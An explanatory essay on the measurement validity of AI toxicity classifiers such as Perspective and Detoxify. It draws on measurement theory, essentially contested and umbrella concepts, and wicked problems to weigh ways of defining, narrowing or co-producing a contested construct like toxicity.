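# Can AI Tools Validly Measure Toxicity and Other Contested Social Concepts?

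## What toxicity classifiers do and what makes a measurement valid

A toxicity classifier is a program that gives a piece of text a score, usually between 0 and 1, estimating how rude, hostile or abusive it is. Related programs score text, faces and images for hate, emotion or moral value. Measurement theorists call such qualities constructs, because nobody can observe them directly in the way one can count the words in a comment. People also disagree about what terms like "toxicity" and "hate" mean, so a tool may produce consistent, precise-looking scores while its users disagree about what it measures.

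*Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025), a study of 110 million messages on the social network Parler, reports example scores from Detoxify, a freely available toxicity classifier. "Catch them and throw them all in prison" scored 0.51, "Time to boycott Amazon" scored 0.10, and a crude insult calling a named person a liar scored 0.84. How bad the prison comment is depends on whom "them" refers to. The writer wants the police to do their job if the thread is about kidnappers, but is calling for persecution if it is about immigrants or everyone who voted for the other party.

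To build a toxicity classifier, developers collect comments and pay or recruit annotators to label each one under written instructions. Suppose two of three annotators call the prison comment toxic. An aggregation rule combines the three judgements into one label. A majority vote makes it "toxic", while an average makes it 0.67.

Developers then train a model on the labelled comments. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, and the version of Detoxify that scored the Parler messages has more than 110 million of them. The training program computes the formula's output for a comment, compares it with the label, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole collection. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, describe an early example, the Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957 to sort images of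 20 by 20 pixels into two classes. It computed a weighted sum of the pixels, chose the class by whether the sum was positive, and corrected the weights after each mistake. Hardt and Recht count that rule as an instance of the method that most machine learning still uses. Rosenblatt did not have to define either class for his machine. Developers who train a toxicity model this way do not give it a definition of toxicity either, so what they mean by the word reaches the model only through the labels.

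The finished model can score texts that no annotator has seen, but it is not obvious what a score of 0.51 means. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* describes Detoxify's output both as the probability that a message is toxic and as a scale that runs up to extreme toxicity. These are different quantities, since a mild insult can be certainly rude without being severe. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) note that scores from Perspective API, the free service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, do not correspond to severity or to the share of annotators who would agree. They say the same of this type of classifier in general. A score of 0.51 is therefore not a sign that the model has registered the ambiguity about "them".

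Last, somebody picks a threshold, the score above which a text counts as toxic. The prison comment counts as toxic at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7, a value some researchers have used with Perspective.

Many people depend on these scores. Publishers such as the New York Times built Perspective into their comment systems. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that use or study the service. In 50 of them, social scientists measured toxicity in online discussion. In 29, AI developers removed high-scoring text from language models' training data. In 61, researchers tested language models, for example by scoring their output. Another 83 used Perspective mainly for comparison with other detectors.

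### Four levels between a word and a score

Several choices lie between the everyday word and the number. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, sorted such choices into four levels for political scientists, who have long had to measure things like democracy. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted the scheme to the evaluation of AI systems:

- The background concept is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a word.
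- The systematised concept is the one explicit definition that somebody chooses from this range for a given measurement.
- The instrument is everything that turns the definition into scores, including guidelines, annotators, aggregation rules and models.
- The measurements are the scores themselves.

Wallach and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to measure how much of a language model's output demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every idea of what demeaning means. To systematise it, the researcher first chooses some groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then a definition, such as text that dehumanises people or threatens their sense of security or dignity. This definition is still too vague for counting, so the researcher turns to social psychology and linguistics for patterns that can be found in text: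 comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. Each pattern becomes an indicator, a variable equal to the number of times the pattern occurs, and the sum of the indicators is the amount of demeaning text. An output that compares women to animals twice and to a disease once scores 3.

Operationalisation, the step from the definition to an instrument, requires new choices. Sociolinguists could do the counting, or members of the groups concerned, or crowdworkers, who cost least but may need more training. Somebody also has to write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, run a pilot and fix whatever confused people.

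Keeping the definition separate from the instrument helps people see which one they disagree about. A reader may object that the demeaning-text scheme leaves out slurs, misses the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational", or gives every pattern the same weight by simply adding the counts. These are objections to the definition, and raising them requires no knowledge of programming. Someone who finds that a bug dropped one of the counts has an objection to the instrument. In the prison comment, the definition determines whether a demand for mass imprisonment is toxic at all, while the model's ability to identify who "they" are is a question about the instrument.

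Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument without first defining the concept precisely. Annotators then have to rely on their own understanding of the word, which may differ from person to person and which nobody can inspect.

The two versions of the scheme differ on whether judging validity includes judging the definition. Adcock and Collier judge validity by how well the scores fit the systematised concept, and treat disputes about the background concept as important but separate. By that standard alone, a tool with a peculiar definition of toxicity could pass as valid. They do add that the ordinary range of meanings limits the choice of definition, and that a researcher who goes outside that range will be misunderstood. Wallach and colleagues test the definition as well as the instrument. Testing both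 seems safer for a word like toxicity, because most people who see a toxicity score will never see the definition behind it.

### Reliability and the kinds of validity

Reliability is how far repeated measurements of the same thing agree. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) distinguishes test–retest reliability, where the same input gets the same output at another time, from inter-rater reliability, where several annotators give one item the same label. A program that never changes gives the same text the same score each time, but a service on a company's servers may not, because the company can swap the model. Hartmann and colleagues cite a rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing language models. A later version of Perspective moved about 10,000 of the prompts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, which cut the number of toxic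 prompts by 49%. The later version may be better, but reliability can't show that, because a tool can give the same wrong answer every time.

Scholars disagree about whether unreliable scores can still be valid. Adcock and Collier describe one camp that counts only systematic error against validity, so that scores with random error may be right on average, and another that requires scores to be free of both kinds of error. The first position makes some sense for a study of a million comments, but less for moderating individual comments, because a random error can still get someone's comment wrongly removed.

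Test theorists now usually define validity as how far evidence and theory support a stated interpretation of a score for a stated use. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and bring together several kinds of evidence.

*Face validity* means that the scores look plausible. Detoxify's scores for the three Parler messages have face validity because a personal insult scores well above a call for a boycott.

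*Content validity* means that the definition and the instrument cover the whole concept and nothing else. A tool that responds only to slurs and swearing misses contempt expressed in polite words. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, called this gap construct underrepresentation. He called the opposite fault, where scores vary with something outside the concept, construct-irrelevant variance. According to Detoxify's documentation, quoted by Hartmann and colleagues, swearing raises the score whatever the author's tone or intent, so a friendly joke may be scored as toxic. Disagreement about the concept also threatens content validity, because one definition can hardly cover conflicting meanings.

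*Convergent validity* means that a measure's scores agree with those of validated measures of the same or a similar concept. Gervais and colleagues compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human codings of political incivility. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the best result at any threshold was an F1 of 0.33, on a scale where 1 means that the tool flags every uncivil tweet and no others. Incivility is similar to toxicity but not identical, so the low score may reflect the difference in definitions, the model's errors, or both. Jacobs and Wallach warn that two measures may also agree because they share a flaw. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so its agreement with Perspective would be weak evidence that either tool is valid.

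*Discriminant validity* means that the scores do not simply track some other concept. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) compared toxicity scores for texts that stigmatise mental illness with scores for texts that do not. The scores overlapped heavily, with an AUC of 0.60, which means that a random stigmatising text outscores a random other text about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This result is reasonable if stigma and toxicity are distinct, as the paper concludes, but it also means that toxicity scores are a poor way to find stigma.

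*Predictive validity* means that the scores predict something outside the instrument that should be related to the concept. For example, comments with high toxicity scores should draw more complaints from other users. Matching the labels in a benchmark (a standard test set) does not establish this. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), which audits published text measures against a list of such criteria, finds that a dataset of implicit hate on Twitter by ElSherief and colleagues has a clear construct and reported reliability, but marks it "no" on predictive validity because its evaluation consists mainly of model performance on benchmarks. Jacobs and Wallach also list hypothesis validity, which means that the scores support interesting hypotheses about the concept, and note that some traditions merge it with predictive validity.

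*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people act on the scores. If a forum deletes every post that scores above 0.5, and so deletes posts in which people quote abuse they have received, that is evidence against using the scores this way. Messick, who brought consequences into the theory, did not want them treated as a separate kind of validity. He also distinguished harm caused by mismeasurement, which is a measurement problem, from harm that follows from an accurate score, which is a policy problem.

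### Why agreement with labels is not enough

Developers usually check a classifier by holding back some labelled examples and counting how often the model's output matches the labels. For example, a site might want to find the demeaning comments in a set of 1,000. In that set, 100 comments demean somebody and 100 contain swearing, with 20 doing both. The site's hurried annotators label the comments that contain swearing as toxic, and no others. A model trained on their labels learns to detect swearing and matches the labels on all 1,000 comments, but it finds only 20 of the 100 demeaning comments and flags 80 that demean nobody. It still correctly classifies 840 of the 1,000 comments as demeaning or not, because most comments neither contain swearing nor demean anybody.

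The example assumes that somebody knows which 100 comments are demeaning, but in practice no such list exists. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the same problem with psychiatrists' ratings. Suppose a psychologist counts dots in a patient's drawing as a sign of "compulsive rigidity" and checks the count against a psychiatrist's rating. Asked about one patient, the psychiatrist explains that the man was easy-going but did lean over to straighten a crooked desk blotter, and that this decided the rating. The dot count may be as good a sign of rigidity as the straightened blotter. The psychiatrist's rating is itself a fallible measure, and so is an annotator's label. Hartmann and colleagues observe that when a toxicity classifier matches a benchmark whose labels come from the same annotation scheme as its training data, the match shows that the classifier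 follows the scheme but leaves open whether the scheme captures toxicity.

Cronbach and Meehl allowed that a measure can improve on the judgements it was first based on. People first trusted the thermometer because it agreed roughly with what felt hot. It then proved more regular than touch. For example, samples of one material melt at nearly the same reading. The kinetic theory of heat eventually explained this regularity. A toxicity classifier could in principle improve on its annotators' judgements in the same way, but it is hard to say what regularity would support it as melting points supported the thermometer, and harder still to say what theory would explain that regularity.

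Agreement over a whole test set can also hide a difference between groups. A tool has measurement invariance if it applies the same construct in the same way to every group. Without it, a gap between two groups' scores may come from the tool rather than from a real difference between the groups. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested this with HateCheck, a suite of test sentences for hate speech detectors. They took 421 sentence templates, 325 of them hateful, that are identical for seven groups except for the group's name. They then prompted four large language models to classify the sentences.

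All four models did very well by the usual standard. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on hateful and on harmless sentences, was above 0.95 on the full suite. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other six groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. For example, Hy4 Preview missed "I really can't stand women like you" but flagged the same sentence for every other group. Overall accuracy barely reflects this gap because women are only one of the seven groups, so an excess of 8.3 points lowers the detection rate over all the matched sentences by only about 1.2 points. A researcher who used Hy4 Preview to compare hatred of women with hatred of Muslims would underestimate hatred of women.

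### Two theories of validity

All these checks produce evidence, but theorists disagree about what the evidence is for. One tradition starts from Cronbach and Meehl, who asked how to defend an interpretation of a test when no outside criterion is good enough. They proposed supporting it with a network of related findings. For example, scores on a test that may measure proneness to anxiety might correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam, and at 0.45 with their fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense they are. A critic might say that the test really measures academic ambition, but that interpretation becomes less plausible if the scores have almost no relation to vocational aims or social class. No single result is decisive, and the anxiety interpretation stands as long as the theory of anxiety predicts the pattern of results.

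Messick extended the idea to uses, arguing that validity belongs to what the scores mean and to the actions people base on them, not to the test itself. So nobody can validate a toxicity classifier once and for all. Evidence that supports using its scores to sort comments for a human moderator may not support using them to delete comments automatically or to compare two countries.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, thought that this tradition had neglected the simple question of whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury expand or contract. In their view, correlations with other measures do not determine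 validity, and researchers should instead study how the attribute produces the score.

The two theories can lead to different verdicts on toxicity, though they seldom would on height or temperature. Suppose half the readers of a forum find the prison comment vicious and the other half find it a fair demand. A follower of Messick can still ask whether a score of 0.51 supports a modest interpretation, for instance that annotators from a certain pool, under certain instructions, would be split over the comment, and whether that interpretation is good enough for the intended use. A follower of Borsboom and colleagues must first ask what the score measures. If toxicity is supposed to be a property of the comment itself, the same for all readers, it may not exist, and then no number of correlations will make the tool valid. If it is the reaction of particular readers, it exists and affects the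 scores through the labels, but the developer then needs to say whose reactions they are.

Each theory addresses a weakness in the other. The causal theory's first condition is that the attribute exists, which helps keep researchers from collecting ever more evidence about something that may not exist. The older tradition can consider the uses and harms of a score, which the causal definition leaves out. The causal theory's first condition is hard to apply to a disputed concept because part of the dispute is whether the attribute exists.

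## Whether contested concepts can be measured at all

A critic who says that toxicity is too vague or too disputed to measure may mean any of three things. Toxicity may be an umbrella concept, covering several overlapping things that share no single defining feature. It may be an essentially contested concept, whose proper use people dispute with reasons on each side. Or labelling comments as toxic may be a wicked problem, a task with no agreed formulation and no test of whether a solution is correct. These difficulties call for different remedies, and one can occur without the others. "Vegetable", for example, covers roots, leaves and fruits that have no obvious feature in common, but few people dispute its use on principle.

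### Umbrella concepts

Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016), in *A Theory of Measurement*, distinguish two kinds of concept that social scientists and doctors try to measure. Pinpoint concepts, such as age, refer to a specific feature. Being a stepmother is also a pinpoint concept because it is unambiguous, even though it depends on social relations. They call the other kind, which includes poverty, health and disability, *Ballung* concepts, after a word the philosopher and sociologist Otto Neurath used. A *Ballungsgebiet* is a congested urban area with no sharp edge, and a Ballung concept likewise packs together many features, often without a central core. The things it covers have what Wittgenstein called a family resemblance, meaning that they resemble one another in different respects but no single feature is common to them all.

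Toxicity seems to cover a family of overlapping cases. People call threats toxic even when they contain no rude words, but they also apply the term to strings of swear words that threaten nobody and to polite, unthreatening claims that some ethnic group is stupid by nature. The political philosopher Alexander Brown argued in 2017 that the term "hate speech" also covers a family of overlapping cases, and that hate speech need not even express hatred.

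A concept that starts out vague is not necessarily an umbrella concept. Temperature was once a rough idea too, and toxicity might become equally precise, but there is some reason to doubt it. Bradburn and colleagues observe that umbrella concepts, or Ballung concepts, tend to come from everyday words that serve many purposes and carry value judgements. A publisher who wants to keep readers, a political scientist who studies hostility between parties and a developer who cleans training data may each need a different part of what "toxic" covers. Philosophers of medicine have produced several fairly successful precise definitions of disease without agreeing on one, and Bradburn and colleagues suggest that this is because the everyday concept can be made precise in more than one way.

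If toxicity is a Ballung concept, its scores support less arithmetic than people usually do with them. On an interval scale, equal differences in score represent equal differences in the thing measured, as with temperature, where the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. Bradburn and colleagues consider interval and ratio scales inappropriate for Ballung concepts. Suppose a tool gives a threat 0.9, an insult 0.6 and a vulgar joke 0.3. Saying that the threat exceeds the insult by as much as the insult exceeds the joke would require a common unit for all three, and nobody has proposed a convincing one. Averages have the same problem, so a forum with a mean score of 0.2 is not necessarily twice as toxic as one with a mean of 0.1.

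### Essentially contested concepts

Some disputes about a word would continue no matter how finely we divided the concept into kinds. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) begins with an ordinary dispute, in which one person says a picture is in oils and another says it is in tempera. Both know what would make either of them right. But two people who disagree about whether the picture is a work of art may agree on every fact about it.

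Both sorts of dispute can arise over the prison comment from Parler. Two readers who disagree only about who "them" refers to can settle the matter by reading the thread. Further facts about the thread won't settle their disagreement if both know that "them" means everyone who voted for the other party, but one finds the comment vicious and the other regards it as the sort of exaggeration that political argument has to tolerate.

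Gallie gave seven conditions for an essentially contested concept, and toxicity meets only some of them.

1. *The concept expresses a value judgement.* Gallie had achievements in mind, such as art, democracy and social justice, whereas "toxic" condemns. Later writers, including the political theorist Michael Freeden, admit concepts that condemn, and toxicity passes only with that amendment.
2. *What people judge is complex, but they judge it as a whole.* Toxicity passes. A reader may be reacting to a comment's wording, its target and its likely effect on the thread all at once.
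3. *People can describe and weigh the parts differently.* Toxicity passes here too, since one moderator may care most about swearing and another about contempt.
4. *The concept is open to change that nobody can predict.* People invent new slurs, and the targets of old ones sometimes adopt them as friendly terms, so toxicity passes.
5. *Each side knows that others dispute its use and has some grasp of their criteria.* This is true of people who argue over moderation rules. It is doubtful for an annotator who labels comments alone and never sees anyone else's labels.
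6. *All sides trace their use to a common exemplar.* Rival accounts of democracy can appeal to a shared history. Toxicity has clear cases, such as a death threat to a stranger, but no original that every side claims to be carrying on.
7. *Competition between the uses helps to sustain or develop the exemplar.* Toxicity can hardly meet this condition if it fails the sixth.

Gallie used the sixth condition to distinguish a contested concept from a confused one, in which people use one word for different things. Toxicity may be partly a confused concept. Two moderators who disagree over swearing might have nothing left to dispute once they use "vulgar" and "contemptuous" for different things. But the readers who disagree about imprisoning the other party's voters would still disagree, even with separate words.

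It is unclear how strictly to apply Gallie's conditions. Pennanen (2021) finds in the dissertation *Essentially Contested Concepts* that readers interpret Gallie's original account differently partly because it is obscure. Jacobs and Wallach use the term "essentially contested" more broadly, for any construct with several context-dependent and sometimes conflicting theoretical understandings. Toxicity easily meets this broader definition, which is enough to cause problems for validity.

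### Wicked problems

"Wicked" describes a task, unlike "contested" and "umbrella", which describe concepts. The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described wicked problems in 1973 with public policy in mind, and listed ten properties, several of which apply to toxicity labelling. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. A site that wants "less toxicity" may want to protect the people whom comments attack, please advertisers or keep readers longer, and each aim suggests different labels. A wicked problem also has no stopping rule, and labelling projects tend to end when the money runs out. Its solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and there is no ultimate test of them, which fairly describes the choice of a labelling guideline. Under a given guideline, though, some labels are wrong, as when an annotator overlooks a slur that the guideline lists.

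Other properties of wicked problems fit labelling less well. Rittel and Webber held that every attempt at a wicked problem counts, because planners cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then easily undo it. Developers, however, can label the same 1,000 comments under two guidelines, compare the results and throw one set away. Rittel and Webber also held that planners have no right to be wrong, since other people live with the consequences, but a bad experimental dataset may hurt nobody. Moderation seems much more wicked than labelling on both counts, because once a site deletes posts based on the scores, a person who loses several may leave and never return.

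Delfina Martinez Pandiani, a computer scientist, applies the idea to pictures in *The wicked problem of naming the intangible* (2024). Computer vision developers increasingly want to label what an image evokes, such as freedom or danger, as well as the objects in it. What an image evokes depends on cultural meanings and on what is visible. She argues that binary thinking cannot handle this, and that yes-or-no frameworks limit technical performance and perpetuate power dynamics. They could perpetuate power dynamics, for example, by letting whoever labels the images settle a disputed meaning for everyone who later searches them.

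*Mind the gaps*, a 2024 dissertation, introduces ARTstract, a dataset of cultural images that illustrates the technical difficulty. Its images for "death" include Vasily Vereshchagin's painting of a heap of skulls, a Panasonic vacuum cleaner advertisement and a picture of fish by Paul Klee. A yes-or-no label doesn't record how much more interpretation the fish require than the skulls. Such varied images are also difficult for the usual image classifiers, which work best when members of a class look alike.

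Her remedy is a "more comprehensive, queer, and situated understanding" of abstract concepts, which draws on cognitive neuroscience. "Situated" here means roughly that meaning depends on the particular viewers and setting, and "queer" suggests refusing to force everything into one of two categories. A comparable step in toxicity labelling would be to record who found a comment toxic and in what context, instead of only recording "yes".

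The case against yes-or-no labels is persuasive, but it does not depend on a concept being wicked. Even for a tame concept like height, "tall" and "not tall" lose most of the information a ruler provides. A finer scale also helps little if nobody has decided what it measures. Martinez Pandiani and Presutti (2023), in *Seeing the Intangible*, a survey of research on classifying images into abstract categories, found that the exact nature of such tasks "remains unclear and tacit". Calling a concept "wicked" can make this worse, because developers who think no formulation is definitive may feel free not to write one down. The term is also hard to reconcile with claims of progress. Martinez Pandiani reports that methods combining computer vision with structured knowledge surpass the previous state of the art in classifying abstract concepts, but that comparison is meaningful only if some set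 of labels is accepted, at least provisionally, as correct.

Wickedness also comes in degrees. Arroyave, Romero Goyeneche and colleagues (2021), in *On the social and cognitive dimensions of wicked environmental problems*, adopt a typology with tame problems at one end, problems that have a clear definition but no clear solution in the middle, and problems that lack both at the other end. They expected invasive species to lie near the tame end because scientists have a clear definition of an invasive species. They placed deforestation in the middle and the wildlife trade, whose boundaries people still debate, at the far end. On this scale, writing down a definition of toxicity makes measuring it less wicked, even if many people would have preferred another definition. Arroyave and colleagues add that people commonly manage wicked problems, rather than solve them, through lasting agreements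 among those involved. For a toxicity classifier, that might mean a dated definition, a public record of objections and a schedule for revising the definition.

### The argument against full validity

A more direct argument against toxicity scores needs neither Gallie's full list nor the idea of wickedness:

1. People have several reasonable understandings of toxicity, and these conflict over some comments.
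2. A single score can follow at most one of the conflicting understandings.
3. A score has full content validity only if it captures the whole concept.
4. So no single score has full content validity as a measure of toxicity.

The first premise is that toxicity covers many things and that people's understandings of it conflict. A developer could try to address the breadth by adding detectors for threats, slurs and contempt, but this would not resolve the conflict. A demand to imprison the other party's voters, for example, deserves perhaps 0.9 on one understanding and 0.1 on another, and a score of 0.5 would be wrong on both. But nearly everyone agrees about death threats and thank-you notes, so one score can serve all parties well in those cases. How much the argument matters in practice depends on how many comments are disputed and whether those are the comments a site wants help with.

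Jacobs and Wallach, who treat contestedness as one part of content validity, state the second premise more cautiously. They say a single operationalisation is unlikely to fully capture a construct that has several theoretical understandings. They describe two traditions. One requires a single agreed understanding before a measure can have content validity, which rules out toxicity scores from the start. The other requires only that researchers state which understanding they are measuring. Jacobs and Wallach take the second view because contested constructs are common and people still want to measure them.

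They think the conclusion is true but less damaging than it sounds. No score has full content validity for toxicity in general, but a score may have a good deal of it for one stated understanding of toxicity. Full content validity is also a very high standard if validity is a matter of degree, and most measures in social science would fail it.

Jacobs and Wallach use a dispute over fairness to show how such a statement can help. COMPAS is a program that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. Angwin and colleagues showed that it wrongly scored black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in another. A tool flags 400 people in the first group, 300 of them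 correctly, and 160 in the second, 120 of them correctly. In both groups, 75% of its flags are correct. Yet among people who will not reoffend, the tool wrongly flags 20% of the first group (100 of 500) and only 5% of the second (40 of 800).

Researchers have since shown that a program like COMPAS cannot satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the dispute is about values, because the two sides understand fairness differently, and that the mathematics hides this from the people the scores affect. Similarly, two teams that report different accuracy for the same toxicity detector may each be correct by their own definition of toxicity.

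An explicit definition of a contested concept may still contain a disputed word. One account of fairness requires similar treatment for similar people, but Jacobs and Wallach point out that similarity is itself essentially contested. Likewise, defining toxicity in terms of disrespect narrows the dispute, but people can still disagree about what counts as disrespect.

### Dropping the word

One response is to stop measuring toxicity and measure narrower things, such as threats, slurs or insults aimed at another user. People can often agree on what a threat is, and can check whether a detector finds threats. If toxicity is partly a confused concept, separating its meanings also removes disagreements that arose only because people used the word to mean different things.

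Bradburn and colleagues list narrowing the definition among the standard ways of handling a Ballung concept, and they use race to illustrate the drawback. Epidemiologists define race by regional heritage, which they can relate to disease risk, while geneticists define it by patterns of genetic variation. Each definition suits its own field, but results based on one do not apply to the other. Toxicity research would divide in the same way, and a finding about slurs would be of little use for understanding threats.

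The narrower measures may also leave out what people cared about. A site with separate detectors for threats, slurs and insults may miss a politely worded comment that an ethnic group is stupid. Somebody still has to decide which narrow things deserve a detector, and this choice involves much of the value judgement that the word "toxic" carried. Dropping the word does almost no harm to a study of how often users threaten politicians, but it does more harm when the people running a site want to know whether their forum is a decent place to talk.

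### Stipulating a definition

Another response is to keep the word, choose one definition and claim validity only for that definition. This is the simplest way to meet Jacobs and Wallach's requirement, and established fields have long done the same. Physicists accept that Newtonian mass differs from what most people mean by "mass". Psychiatrists use a manual that defines each disorder by a list of criteria, which is meant to help different doctors reach the same diagnosis.

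Bradburn and colleagues note that the psychiatric manual's categories are less helpful in research, presumably because patients who meet the same criteria may be ill from different causes. At the extreme, a researcher defines a concept as whatever a procedure measures, as when people say that IQ is just what IQ tests measure. That makes it hard to show that any other procedure measures the same thing. If toxicity meant Perspective's output, no rival tool could measure it better.

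Measuring toxicity is also difficult because "toxic" is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. *Democratising Measurement* (Alexandrova and Fabian, 2022) uses the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's account of thick concepts, in which facts guide their use, their use supports conclusions about what to do, and people's interests and values determine what falls under them. The paper's example is wellbeing, but the account also fits toxicity. People look at a comment's words before calling it toxic, treat the label as a reason to remove the comment, and group insults with threats because both damage something they value.

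Researchers can try to remove the value judgment from a concept by stipulating a definition. The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought this was possible in principle. A scientist can report that an animal is anaemic by an agreed definition without judging how badly it is faring. A developer could likewise report that a comment is "toxic" by a stipulated definition and leave others to judge whether that is bad. Alexandrova and Fabian accept this approach for theoretical work far from any application, but they think that in work close to policy it neglects scientists' duty to anticipate misuse. A moderator who sees "toxic: 0.84" beside a comment will probably read it as a condemnation, however the developer defined the term.

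If a measure of a contested concept keeps its value judgement, researchers can make that judgement themselves and argue for it, but Alexandrova and Fabian see a danger of coercion when the measure governs other people's lives. They prefer co-production, in which researchers share the decision with those people and with the organisations that will use the measure.

Turn2us, a British charity, wanted to measure how far people in financial hardship were "thriving". A first survey drew 1,550 responses. A working group of academics, charity staff and people who had experienced financial insecurity then held 23 interviews with one another and drafted a theory of thriving. Twelve more people with experience of hardship examined the draft at a workshop. The process produced a detailed concept and some possible survey questions, but no validated scale. It shows that people can define a thick concept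 together, but not whether they can measure it well.

Co-production would be harder to apply to toxicity. Turn2us has a fairly definite group of users, whereas a classifier may score comments from many countries for purposes its makers never hear about. Alexandrova and Fabian concede that co-production may not suit large and diverse populations, and that organisations can use participation as public relations. The method looks more promising for a single forum than for a general-purpose tool.

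Ohnesorge (2025) argues in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* that people who want measures to reflect stakeholders' values assume, without evidence, that successful quantification can take many different routes. His counterexample is the size of earthquakes. Early scales ranked an earthquake's intensity at each place by effects that residents could report, up to "general panic" and a "great disaster". They were useful for mapping danger, but the steps between levels had no fixed size, and different signs could put the same earthquake at different levels. From 1935 seismologists moved to magnitude scales, and later to one based on the physical mechanism at the source. These gave differences between numbers on the scale a clear meaning. To achieve this, seismologists had to change what "earthquake size" meant and set aside most of what residents cared about.

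One case can show that public values and precise measurement sometimes conflict, but not how often. The comparison also favours co-production in one respect, because seismologists who ignored residents gained a physical quantity that behaves the same way across regions and instruments. No comparable quantity is in sight for toxicity, so a developer who ignores the public loses legitimacy for little gain in precision. Ohnesorge also reports that seismologists in this century had to revive intensity scales because the precise scales were of little use for reducing local risk. Rough categories that a forum's members understand may likewise serve it better than a score to two decimal places.

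### Reporting several scores

A developer who does not want to choose one understanding of a concept can measure several and report them side by side. Bradburn and colleagues also recognise this as a way to represent a Ballung concept. One index of hospital quality, for example, has separate measures of staffing, reputation and outcomes such as death rates. A toxicity tool could report separate figures for threats, slurs and contempt. It could also report figures for rival understandings of toxicity as a whole, such as what the targets of a comment find degrading and what exceeds the limits of rough political argument. The demand to imprison the other party's voters might score high on the measure of degradation and low on the measure of political limits, and readers would see why people disagree about it.

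Averaging three detectors to reduce error makes sense if each is an imperfect attempt at the same correct value, as with three thermometers in one room. It doesn't make sense for scores based on rival understandings of a concept, because those scores have no correct value in common.

A list of scores often fails to rank things. Suppose one forum has 40 insults and 5 threats per 1,000 comments, and another has 10 insults and 15 threats. Neither is worse on both counts. Adding the counts gives 45 against 25, so the first forum looks worse. If a threat counts as much as five insults, the totals are 65 and 85, and the second looks worse. Bradburn and colleagues hold that in such cases there may be no fact about which is higher overall, and that the problem is in the concept, not the measure.

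People who have to make decisions still want a single number, and the weights used to produce it can be hard to defend. The Hamilton scale for depression allows up to 4 points for suicidality and up to 6 for insomnia, so a drug that only helps patients sleep could improve their scores. A site that deletes comments based on a weighted total faces the same risk. If it publishes the separate scores and the weights, users can at least see which judgement to challenge.

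### Measuring perceptions

The remaining response is to measure how people perceive a comment rather than how toxic the comment itself is. A developer could estimate, for example, what share of a forum's adult readers would call it hostile. This share plainly exists, which satisfies the first condition of Borsboom and colleagues' causal theory, and it can be estimated with ordinary statistics. If 70 of 100 randomly chosen readers call the comment hostile, the share among all readers is probably within about 9 percentage points of 70%. The result includes readers' disagreement, so the developer doesn't have to decide which readers are right.

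However, people's perceptions may be a poor measure of the concept itself. The hospital index used a survey of specialist doctors to estimate quality of care, which is difficult to measure directly. But a hospital can keep a good reputation after its care has declined. Similarly, readers can miss an insult in coded language, or find a comment hostile only because they dislike the speaker's accent or politics.

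The result can also depend on which readers are asked. If a comment degrades a group that makes up 5% of a forum, and only members of that group notice, at most 5% of the forum will call it hostile. A site that removes comments only when more than 50% of readers call them hostile would leave it up. The developer could ask only the people a comment targets, but that again requires a judgement about whose view should count.

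Supporters of life-satisfaction surveys call them democratic because respondents judge their lives by whatever they think important. Alexandrova and Fabian reply that nobody asked the respondents whether life satisfaction represents their idea of wellbeing, or whether a scale from 1 to 10 captures it. Annotators who answer "Is this comment toxic?" by their own standards are in the same position, because the developer still decides what to ask, whom to ask and what to do with the answers.

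## How a loose word becomes a definition and an instruction

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make people leave a discussion". The first part of this definition describes the comment, while the second is a prediction about what other people will do after reading it.

The prediction comes from the project's history. In *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) traced Perspective's development through interviews and published documents. The project grew out of a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women whom Gamergate, an online harassment campaign connected with video games, had tried to silence. The staff concluded that harassment makes people hold back their views or give up on conversations. They also cited a Pew survey in which 27% of American internet users said they had decided not to post something after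 seeing someone harassed.

"Toxicity" fits this concern better than "hate" or "abuse". "Hate" suggests a motive, which readers can't observe, and often a target group, while "abuse" suggests a victim. A quarrel about cycle lanes can drive people out of a forum even if it involves neither hate nor abuse.

The word also makes the problem sound more scientific than it is. Tech Policy Press' *Examining the use of the words health and toxicity in content moderation* reports researchers' argument that platforms which treat "toxic" as something quantifiable can reduce a complex social problem to one that machine learning can solve. The chemical comparison is also misleading. Whether a substance is poisonous depends on who swallows it (chocolate that is safe for a child can kill a dog), but Perspective scores text regardless of who reads it.

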